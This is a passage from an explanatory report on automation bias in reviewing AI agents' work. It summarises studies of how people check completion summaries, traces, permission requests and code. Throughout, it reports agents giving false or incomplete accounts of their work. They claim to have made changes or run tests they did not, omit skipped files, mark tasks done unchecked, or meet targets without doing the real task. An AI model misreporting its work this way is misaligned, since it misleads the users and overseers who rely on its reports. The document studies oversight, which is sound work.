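
Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions or inventions because only a reader who knows what should have been there can spot them. Park and colleagues suggest that readers may also assume a missing step was too obvious to mention and supply it themselves. In their study, 27.5 percent of the participants who read reasoning with an omission both missed it and reported high agreement or trust, compared with 14.5 percent for contradictions and 13.0 percent for inventions.

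A summary is supposed to leave things out, so a gap in it looks even less suspicious than a gap in an argument. For example, some agents in Smyth and colleagues' tests did not mention that they had skipped files, and the shop owner's agent left out the failed test.

Park's participants could also use the picture and the description in front of them to work out which step was missing or which detail was false. Someone who reads only an agent's summary can't make that comparison. A one-page brief doesn't show that the agent never opened the twelfth file, and a false claim such as "I ran the full test suite" reads the same as a true one. The detection rates in the table are therefore probably too high for someone who reads only the summary.

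Omissions are also common in what AI systems write. Park and colleagues examined ordinary reasoning by six models about such scenarios and found omissions in roughly 56 to 68 percent of it. Like people, AI checkers were worse at spotting omissions than other errors. In a repeated test, they identified all of the planted contradictions and 95.6 percent of the inventions, but only 28.4 percent of the omissions. When asked specifically about missing steps, a checker detected 90 percent of omissions but also raised false alarms on half of the sound reasoning.

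### Hedged wording and its cost

If confident wording hides errors, agents could express more doubt. Wu and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which people were more likely to verify an AI's answer themselves when it included a phrase such as "I'm not sure". First-person expressions of uncertainty also made people in these experiments less likely to rely on wrong answers.

Hedging is most useful when it distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Steyvers and colleagues tested this using the probability that a model assigned to its own answer, which users normally do not see. Each explanation opened with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's actual confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a UC Irvine announcement (2025), Steyvers describes the original problem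 as a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

Hedging every answer would give readers no such help, and it could lead them to reject right answers. Yazan and colleagues' study suggests that doubt can be indiscriminate. Participants rated how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. A one-standard-deviation increase in this rating lowered the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer by about 85 percent and the odds of agreeing with a right one by about 79 percent. People gave the rating after they had answered, so some may have called a question difficult because they had already decided that the chatbot was wrong.

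Low trust has a similar drawback among professionals. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed a series of simulated patients, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their own. After each case they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, doctors adopted its diagnosis 26 percent of the time if their trust was high and 8 percent if it was lower. When it disagreed and was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68 percent of the time if their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

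These figures concern trust, not hedged wording, and the researchers did not assign the doctors to trust or distrust the AI. They do show that people who are less easily misled can also benefit less from help. Srinivasan and Thomason reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent by giving people reasons for the AI's answer when their trust was low and reasons against it when their trust was high.

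How much harm a hedge in an agent's summary does depends on what the user does next. A doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis may settle on a wrong one, but a shop owner who doubts a true report can check it in a minute by typing an old discount code into the checkout page. If no quick check exists, the owner may redo finished work or stop using the agent. In Advani's simulated retail tasks, about 12 percent of success reports were false, so a standard warning on every report would have cast doubt on roughly seven true reports for each false one.

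### From answers to reports of finished work

Kim and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to other uses of AI, including the automation of tasks. In most of the experiments in this section, readers could partly assess an answer or judgement by thinking about it. Someone who knows little about Brazil can still see, for example, that 213 million is about half of 430 million. But readers of a completion summary can't work out by thinking whether the agent ran a test. They therefore have fewer clues in the text and may depend more on its length and tone, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

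The experiments also drew people's attention to the possibility of error. Park and colleagues asked whether the reasoning contained an error, and Steyvers and colleagues asked how likely each answer was to be right. People probably check more when they know that someone is watching. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT on a video call while they described their thoughts to a researcher. They checked sources 63.8 percent of the time, compared with 25.8 percent in the online experiment, although the questions and chatbots also differed.

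Theta and Yazan's chatbot was also wrong unusually often, in half of its answers, while most of the success reports in Advani's retail tasks were true. A habit of accepting whatever the system reports is more reasonable when most reports are true, but it is also harder to unlearn because the user sees fewer failures.

In one respect, completion summaries may be more persuasive than the explanations in these studies. Theta's explanations gave reasons why an answer was correct, not a record of how a model had reached it. Yet in the preliminary study with ChatGPT, nine of the 16 participants took similar explanations as at least partly faithful accounts of how the system reached its answers, especially when the explanations included sources or numbered steps. A completion summary is explicitly an account of what the agent did, so readers have even more reason to treat it as a record.

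## Do people find the errors when they review an agent's finished task?

Someone reviewing an agent's finished task can usually open the trace, a record of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people use traces. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. They reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser. Its screen shows the agent's plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer, so participants saw much more than a completion summary.

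### Pizza, tuna and aquarium tickets

In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once. The agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to a shopping cart, save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to an alphabetized file, and calculate how much annual passes would save a family of four over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan or take over the browser, so a wrong result meant that both the person and the agent had failed. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve aquarium calculations were wrong.

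The wrong pizza order is the closest parallel to the lamp at Three Mile Island. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log recorded three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

For most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had not scrolled through the site's appetizer section, although its heading was visible. A reader cannot tell from the list alone what is missing. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes, but decided that five was "probably good enough".

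The aquarium task went worst. For six participants, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. The saving in dollars looks equally precise whether the prices behind it are real or guessed. Three of the six noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching.

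Participants who noticed a problem did not always check further. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said this "kinda defeats the point", but trusted the result anyway.

### Three ways to summarise the work

Participants had found the full trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a short written justification with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer and ticked off those the agent had met. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace was still available beside each display.

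Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they had set each task and come back to find it finished, and then to decide whether the output was correct.

| Display | Right judgement when the output was wrong | Right judgement when the output was correct | Average time on wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
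| Requirements | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

With every display, people were much better at accepting correct work than at rejecting wrong work. The differences between the displays are less certain. The percentages for wrong outputs correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so the best and worst displays differed by six judgements. Each display also had its own set of tasks, and one set may have been easier. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study, so the two samples are not independent.

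### "The overall process looks quite reasonable"

Participants who accepted a wrong output most often said the agent had gone about the task sensibly, a reason given by six of the 12. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they could have followed a similar one. Another believed the result because the steps the agent "followed from the plan seem logical".

Judging a result by the agent's process makes some sense. Six participants also used the process to find errors or gaps, for example when the agent had left out one of the criteria in the request. A bad process is good evidence of a bad result, but a sensible process is much weaker evidence that the result is right, because any step can fail. For example, looking up the youth price and multiplying it by four is the right way to work out the cost of a child's tickets, but it gives the wrong answer if the price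 is a guess.

In the terms used for indicator lights, a plan is a command indication, since it shows what the agent set out to do. Someone who approves the result because the plan was good has confirmed the command but only inferred the state. This may be why the flowchart did worst on wrong outputs, since it gave the most prominence to the sequence of steps and hid how the agent had carried them out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers taking the same shortcut, treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

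Visible evidence could mislead people in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong output because they could see the information they would have relied on themselves. Others believed they had checked thoroughly but had not opened every screenshot.

### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the requirements list. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement led to highlighted passages in the trace and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, and half the outputs were wrong. They judged four tasks with this display and four with something close to the ordinary Magentic-UI screen.

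When people correctly rejected a wrong output, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9 to 77.1 percent, or two more right judgements out of 48. The other reported averages imply that the whole gain came from correct outputs, two of which people wrongly rejected with the old display and none with the new one. With each display, people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong outputs.

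Participants also rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7:

| Judgement | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct output | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong output | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong output | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the old display, people who accepted a wrong output were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a correct one. This difference disappeared with the new display. Such doubt is useful because it could prompt people to check a result again before acting on it.

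Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may be part of the cause. They had added the marks by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a check mark. The faulty pizza order would therefore have had one beside all three items.

Such a mark works much like the lamp at Three Mile Island, which showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. The check mark turned green when the agent recorded success, even if the agent had failed. Yellow and red marks showed problems that the agent had recognised, but the marks, like the lamp, could not reveal a fault that their source did not record. The check mark may be more misleading than the lamp because it looks like the result of an inspection. A reader who compares it with the trace will find that they agree, because the mark is copied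 from the trace.

The experiment does not show that the marks caused the extra confidence, because the new display also added highlights, links and a list of assumptions, any of which could have made people feel better informed. One participant did complain that the check mark made the system seem "100% confident".

### How far the three studies can be trusted

Each study had 12 people, so the estimates are very imprecise. In the third study, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from a moderate loss (−0.52 standard deviations) to a large gain (0.94). The interval for the change in time taken to reject a wrong output includes zero. The interval for the rise in confidence among people who accepted wrong outputs is 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. The new display may therefore help people find errors more than this experiment could detect, and its effect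 on confidence may be very small.

The participants also all worked for the same technology firm and reviewed the same agent. The researchers told them to judge whether each output was correct. Many participants in the third study could check by doing the task themselves in the browser, but several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. People who have not been asked to look for errors would probably find fewer.

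In one case in *GAUGE* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate customer service agents, a customer wanted to change all his pending T-shirt orders. The agent reported that "both modifications have been completed successfully", but it had left one of the orders unchanged. A human panel still gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7 for satisfaction. The panel was rating the service and not checking the orders, but most customers are in the same position.

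### Programmers whose checks all passed

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with a laboratory study of 36 people who could program in Python. The study is larger than the Microsoft studies and independent of them. It is also closer to ordinary work, because participants had to deliver working code instead of giving a verdict. In each of six tasks, participants asked a coding agent to write a function, and could then read the code, try it out, question the agent or make changes. The function had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it over, and the researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

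In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it, so, as in the Microsoft study, confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

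In 65 of these 71 failures, participants did more than the compulsory checks. In 23 cases they did only something generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could expose the defect. Five times, they had that evidence but did not understand what it meant, much like the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments who opened the right readings without taking them in.

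One task shows why generic checks failed. The function was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds. The supplied example and a test with a cancelled charge could both miss this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. In the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile, the generic checks had a *d* close to zero, meaning they had almost no chance of exposing the fault. They still took time, and they may have reassured people. One participant said that when the tests and the compulsory check had both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports the same habit from interviews with 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated test results as guarantees that code was correct.

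Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success rates ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task, so the overall figure of 39 percent depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

Two of the other tasks contained an obvious defect that made the checks fail. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. They lost caution much faster than the students Manzey and colleagues observed, who stayed careful through 20 correct diagnoses. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and over the whole study participants caught silent defects about equally often before and after an obvious failure (39 and 40 percent).

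A second experiment with programmers also found that they were better at accepting good work than at rejecting bad work. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result, for example that a returned list is in order and has no duplicates. Participants recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions as correct but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones as incorrect, which is no better than guessing between two answers. They were about equally confident in both cases, at around 4 out of 5. Adding a written explanation did not improve accuracy overall, and poor explanations made people more confident than no explanation.

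### Data analysts and business users

Professional data analysts have skills and habits that should help them catch an AI's mistakes. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 analysts at a large software company review AI-generated analyses. In 39 of the 52 reviews, the analysis contained errors. The analysts could see the AI's explanation, its code, and the data before, during and after each calculation.

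In 41 of the 52 reviews, the analysts began with the procedure, asking what the AI had done. They tended to look at the data and ask whether the result made sense only after something had looked wrong. An analyst who finds nothing odd in the procedure may therefore never look closely at the result. Like the Microsoft participants, some analysts gained confidence from the procedure. One concluded that it "seems reasonable to me", and another was reassured because the steps matched what they would have done.

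The AI's explanation could also distort how analysts checked its work. In one task, the AI had to find how many items bought in November customers had returned. It counted every unit returned, but the analysis called for the number of different products. One analyst looked through the original data but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. The result matched this expectation, so the analyst approved it. Comparing an answer with an expectation is a good check only if the expectation comes from a source other than the AI. Another analyst relied on general knowledge to check a list of the most profitable Bollywood films, and objected that *Jurassic World* is not a Bollywood film.

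Gu and colleagues set out to study how analysts work, not to measure how many errors they find, so their study cannot confirm the Microsoft percentages. But it suggests that the "reasonable process" justification is common among people who review this kind of work for a living.

People without technical training had more trouble. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to list the shortcomings in eight AI analyses of sales data. They did not see the code, only a written account of each analysis, which the researchers had edited to make sure it was faithful and complete. Every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus. Even so, participants did not consistently find any of the flaws, and everyone missed some that could have led to bad business decisions.

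Participants could have spotted many of the flaws without knowing statistics. For example, most did not object when the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. They were better at spotting faulty steps than missing ones, as Park and colleagues' participants were with errors in reasoning. More severe failures may generally be harder to notice. The 73 experienced users of agents surveyed in *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) rated them that way, but the survey did not test what they would detect.

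### When a different display did help

Some other displays have improved accuracy as well as speed. When Virk and Liu laid out each analysis as separate steps for a second group of professionals, eight of nine noticed that the AI had tested only one price after being asked to consider a range, compared with five of ten in the original group. The layout did little to help people notice most other flaws, and when the researchers added alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed the single price.

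*From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared reviewing an agent's finished task in an ordinary chat with reviewing it as a diagram-like workflow, and people who saw the workflow judged the result better. This seems to conflict with the flowchart's poor results in the Microsoft study, but the kind of error may explain the difference. In one task, the agent had failed to connect one step to another. None of the people who saw the chat found this error, and only two of the six who saw the workflow did. A diagram can expose a missing connection, but it can't show that the agent guessed a price within a step that belongs there.

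In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people with experience of coding agents answered questions about ten traces from real programming sessions. They did better and worked faster with a visual display of the trace than with the agent's raw logs. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. Someone asked to locate an error already knows there is one, whereas the participant with the pizza order had no reason to suspect anything was missing from the cart.

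## How often do users check agents' work in everyday use?

The people in those studies reviewed an agent's work because a researcher had asked them to. Everyday users have no such instruction and can close the window as soon as the agent reports that it has finished. The most useful figure would be the share of completion summaries that users compare with other evidence, but no published study appears to have measured it. Measuring it would require a record of everything users looked at after reading a summary, like the click logs in Bahner and colleagues' experiments, but much of that checking happens in other programs, where the agent's developer can't see it.

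Researchers have instead measured how often people approve an agent's actions in advance, interrupt the agent, or object to its work afterwards. They have also asked people what they usually do. Approvals and interruptions happen before the completion summary, so they show how closely people supervise agents but not whether they check the final report. Most of the evidence is about programming, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, one of the most popular programming agents.

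### Approving actions in advance

Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. Both articles promote a feature that replaces most of the requests with an automatic check, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to argue that people approve them without reading.

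A high approval rate alone does not show that users approve requests without reading them. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous and the others are harmless. A perfectly attentive user would approve 99 percent of them, and a user who never read any would approve 100 percent. Real users approve a smaller share than either, so some of their refusals probably have nothing to do with danger. Measuring attention requires knowing how often people approve requests they should refuse.

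Anthropic tested how often people refuse a dangerous permission request, using 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

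This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97 percent figure, although the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose from a destructive command. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents, a higher rate than for commands. Plans take longer to read than commands, but they also give users more to disagree with, so the higher rate may not mean that users read plans more closely.

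A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off, and 62 percent of users have turned them off at some point or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. People who no longer approve each step see less of the work as it happens, so they depend more on the agent's final report.

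### Interrupting the agent

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. Anthropic found this in an analysis of millions of interactions, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent, where a turn is the work an agent does in response to one message.

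Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Beginners approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures don't show that the extra interruptions make up for the approvals users have given up. Even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted. People who were comfortable with automation from the start may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions, in which case experience would not be the cause.

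Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than a mistake. They interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent, and to do the next step themselves, such as testing the result, in 7 percent. Users in the last group may have been about to check the work thoroughly, but the log records their interruptions the same way as those of users who were tired of waiting.

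### Objecting to finished work

Users object far more often after an agent stops than while it is working. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 18,000 sessions from public software projects. The sessions are an expanded version of the collection that Yang and colleagues used to study false reports. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns and objected after 45.7 percent, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Together, these made up about half of all turns. An AI model sorted the messages, and the researchers checked its judgements against those of human experts.

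Users who object to every second response are not accepting everything, but an objection doesn't show that they went looking for problems. The shop owner might complain about the colour of a button on the checkout page and never test the discount code. When users raise no objection, they may have checked the work and found it correct, or they may not have looked.

The rate of pushback was similar when people wrote code themselves and when they were "vibe coding", which Baumann and colleagues define as sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code that the user saved to the project. Vibe coding made up 41 percent of all sessions. People who leave nearly all the coding to an agent evidently still react to what it does, though some may be reacting to what they see on the screen rather than to the code.

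The amount of agent-written code that users keep is another indication of how closely they check it. Users left out 29.8 percent of the code agents produced overall, 31.7 percent when people and agents wrote the code together, and 26.7 percent in vibe coding. Baumann and colleagues note that the share may have been lower in vibe coding because the agents produced more suitable code or because users examined it less.

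The rate of security flaws fits the second explanation. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 saved lines in vibe coding, compared with 0.15 in shared work and 0.12 when people wrote everything. But agents may write less secure code, so more flaws could get through even if users checked just as carefully.

The sessions come from developers who chose to log their work with an agent on public projects. They are early adopters, and people who expect others to see their work may take more care with it than the average user.

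In Tang and colleagues' larger set of sessions, most disputes had no visible resolution in the log. Users resolved 91.49 percent of the rest by explicitly correcting the agent. After a user objected, agents rarely fixed the problem until the user explained what was wrong, so a false report that nobody challenges is likely to go uncorrected.

A rough comparison of two studies suggests that many false reports go unchallenged. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37 of every 100 reports, while Tang and colleagues found only about 18 complaints about misreporting per 100 sessions, even though a session can contain several reports. But many of the unfaithful claims were minor and the studies covered different mixes of tools, so the gap does not measure how many false reports users miss.

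### Work that looks finished

Outside programming, the best evidence comes from ordinary conversations with a chatbot. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) used an AI model to look for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January. In 1,209 of these, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool.

People gave Claude more direction in conversations with artifacts than in other conversations. The share who clarified their goal was 14.7 percentage points higher, and the share who specified a format was 14.5 points higher. But they evaluated the results less. Fact-checking was 3.7 points lower, pointing out missing context was 5.2 points lower, and asking Claude to explain its reasoning was 3.1 points lower.

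One possible reason is that people treat work as finished when it looks finished. If so, a polished document could have the same effect as a confident completion summary, and an agent often delivers both. Anthropic also suggests that factual precision may matter less in these tasks, such as designing a screen layout, and that people may check the result elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

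The index could not detect checks made outside the chat. A user who tried every button in a new app would have checked it far better than one who asked Claude whether it worked, but only the second user's check would appear in the conversation. The small declines therefore show that people questioned artifacts less within the chat, but total checking may have gone up or down.

Anthropic also left out conversations without several exchanges, which excluded users who took the first answer and left. Those users may have checked less than the people in the sample, or at least said less about checking.

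### How often agents check their own work

A user's failure to check matters less if the agent has already tested its work properly. *Soei* (2026), which proposes a system for linking agents' claims to evidence, also analyzes 893 episodes from everyday use in which an agent changed code. In about a quarter of them, the agent returned control to the user without any independent check after its last edit.

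The agents also kept to-do lists and marked items as completed. Of 322 items that involved an edit, they marked 186 (57.8 percent) as completed without first checking the edit. Like the lamp at Three Mile Island, such a mark shows that the agent has issued the change, not that the change works. The researchers reviewed 30 of the episodes their program had classified as unchecked and agreed with 25 of the classifications, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

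When the agents checked their work, they mostly ran what they had changed. Formal tests made up only 4.5 percent of their checks. Running a program can reveal a crash, but the shop's checkout page would have loaded normally while still accepting expired codes.

Session logs often contain little evidence of whether users checked the agent's work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Of the software workers' sessions that produced code, an AI model judged 89 percent to be at least partly successful. Only 34 percent met a stricter standard of full success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's confirmation. Many of the others may have succeeded too, since a user who tests the result and is satisfied has little reason to tell the agent.

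### What developers say they do

Surveys can cover checks that logs don't record. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents, half of them daily. To review an agent's code, 63 percent compared it with the requirements, 56 percent inspected diffs (displays of changed lines), and 38 percent relied on automated tests. Only 20 percent logged or audited the agent's actions. This is the closest available figure for how many developers use traces, but some of them may keep logs without reading them.

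These are percentages of people, not of reports, so the 56 percent figure does not mean that developers check 56 percent of what agents produce. A developer who inspects every diff and one who inspects a diff once a month could both have given the same survey answer.

Fifty-two percent of respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Yet 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents write, so at least a fifth gave both answers. These respondents may review carefully but fall behind, or they may call a review careful without reading every line. Half of all respondents found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 41 percent said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

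Among developers who reviewed code carefully, 61 percent often approved permission requests for at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that reviewing code and reviewing permission requests are separate habits. This further limits what Anthropic's approval figures can show, since someone who approves every request without reading it may still study the finished code.

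Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved permission requests for some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents.

Developers who review other people's submissions describe themselves as more sceptical. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Almost two-thirds (64.9 percent) initially trusted the AI-written ones less. They also reported different ways of dealing with complicated or uncertain code:

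| Reported practice | Code written by a person | Code written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Run or inspect tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite part of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Ask the author, or the person who instructed the AI, to explain | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Block approval until an uncertainty is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The pull request description is this study's closest equivalent to a completion summary. When reviewers ranked eight activities by time spent, working out a change's purpose from its description fell from an average rank of 3.0 for human-written code to 4.0 for AI-written code, while running the code rose from 6.0 to 4.9. The reviewers therefore reported spending relatively less time on the description and more on testing the work itself when an AI wrote the code.

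The surveyed developers described more caution than programmers showed in the laboratory. Only 15.0 percent said they trusted complicated AI-written code if the tests passed, whereas many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants handed over defective code with high confidence after it had passed the compulsory checks. The survey respondents may have described what they think a good reviewer should do. Rahman and colleagues also recruited partly from developers who had posted review comments on public projects, so their sample included people who already review code. Rahman and colleagues cite studies of project records in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review.

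A person who gives work to an agent may lack a reviewer's skills or sense of duty. In a survey cited in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), less experienced developers reported the largest productivity gains from agents and the most difficulty reviewing the agents' work. The paper adds that automated tests may only change what a user has to check, because someone must still decide whether the tests reflect what the user wanted.

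### Failures that are hard to notice

Users can describe a false report only if they find out about it. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and found 4,367 about an agent handling a task in a way the user had not expected. These posts described 6,623 failures, and in 679 of them (10.3 percent) the agent had reported an action it did not take. One user discovered only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, contrary to its report.

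In the second part of the study, 73 experienced users of agents each read descriptions of five of the 23 kinds of failure the researchers had identified. They rated how serious each one was and how easy it would be to notice. Failures rated as more serious tended to be rated as harder to notice, with a fairly strong correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. The failures rated as both serious and hard to notice included agents reporting actions they had not taken.

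Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, and they may have judged some failures serious because they imagined not noticing them. But if their impressions are accurate, users who wait for visible signs of trouble will tend to miss the most serious failures.

Participants also described how they had responded to failures, or would respond. The most common long-term response overall was changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36 percent of the measures proposed by people who had experienced the failure in question. When the agent had misreported something or met a target without doing the real task, people tended to turn to checking by hand. After an agent changed more than it should have, one participant began reviewing diffs "rather than trusting the agent's summary of what it changed".

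People who had experienced a particular type of failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who considered it plausible but had never experienced it. They were also more willing to delegate to an agent again. Some may have learned to catch the problem, while others may have become used to it. People who found a failure intolerable may also have stopped using agents, so the study would not have included them.

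Participants often failed to recall agent failures they had experienced until they were prompted. When asked at the start to recall an agent failing them, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind the study covered. They recognised many more after reading the scenarios. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apologies, 13 said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Surveys that ask developers how often they check an agent's work also rely on memory, and developers probably forget skipped checks even more easily than failures.

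## Do summaries produce stronger or weaker automation bias than lights?

Everyday users probably leave many completion summaries unchecked, but not every summary is worth checking. Automation bias is the gap between how much people check and how much they should, so a signal that people check less may still produce less bias if it deserves more trust.

### When does a missed check count as bias?

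In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missing a fault does not prove an operator was complacent. An operator with several instruments can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides attention perfectly will miss some faults. To show complacency, researchers would have to show that the operator looked less often than an optimal monitor, who best balances the effort of looking against the consequences of missing something. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the system's design may be at fault.

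*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* derives the optimal monitoring strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task and applies it to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that they had grown complacent. The model's optimal strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas the rule *p* × *d* × *L* > *c* justifies less checking when a fault is less likely. Whether an operator counts as complacent therefore depends partly on the model.

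One reply to the objection is to define the necessary checks before the experiment starts, as Manzey and colleagues did by listing the readings a student had to open to confirm each diagnosis. However, those are the readings needed for proof, and an optimal monitor might open fewer after an aid has been right 18 times in a row. The objection also does not apply to the students who opened every reading but failed to take in what they saw, since they had already done the work of opening them. It is hard to apply to Skitka's flight simulation too, because the students had accurate gauges in front of them.

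Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist quoted by Aerossurance, suggested dropping the word "complacency" and asking whether people failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. In the checking rule, people who fail to see a risk underestimate *p*, while people who accept it may have judged correctly that *L* is small. In 2015, British track workers walked back safely from a job without first having trains stopped. They assumed they could do the same after lunch, and had a near miss. They underestimated *p* by relying on one safe walk, which is very weak evidence that the next will be safe.

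People can also check too much, or check the wrong things. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, write that operators often rely too little on alarm systems, so that the operator and the alarm together perform worse than the alarm alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) treats following an AI too often or too rarely and following it on the wrong occasions as separate sources of loss. A user who opens the trace for one report in five may be checking the right number of reports but the wrong ones.

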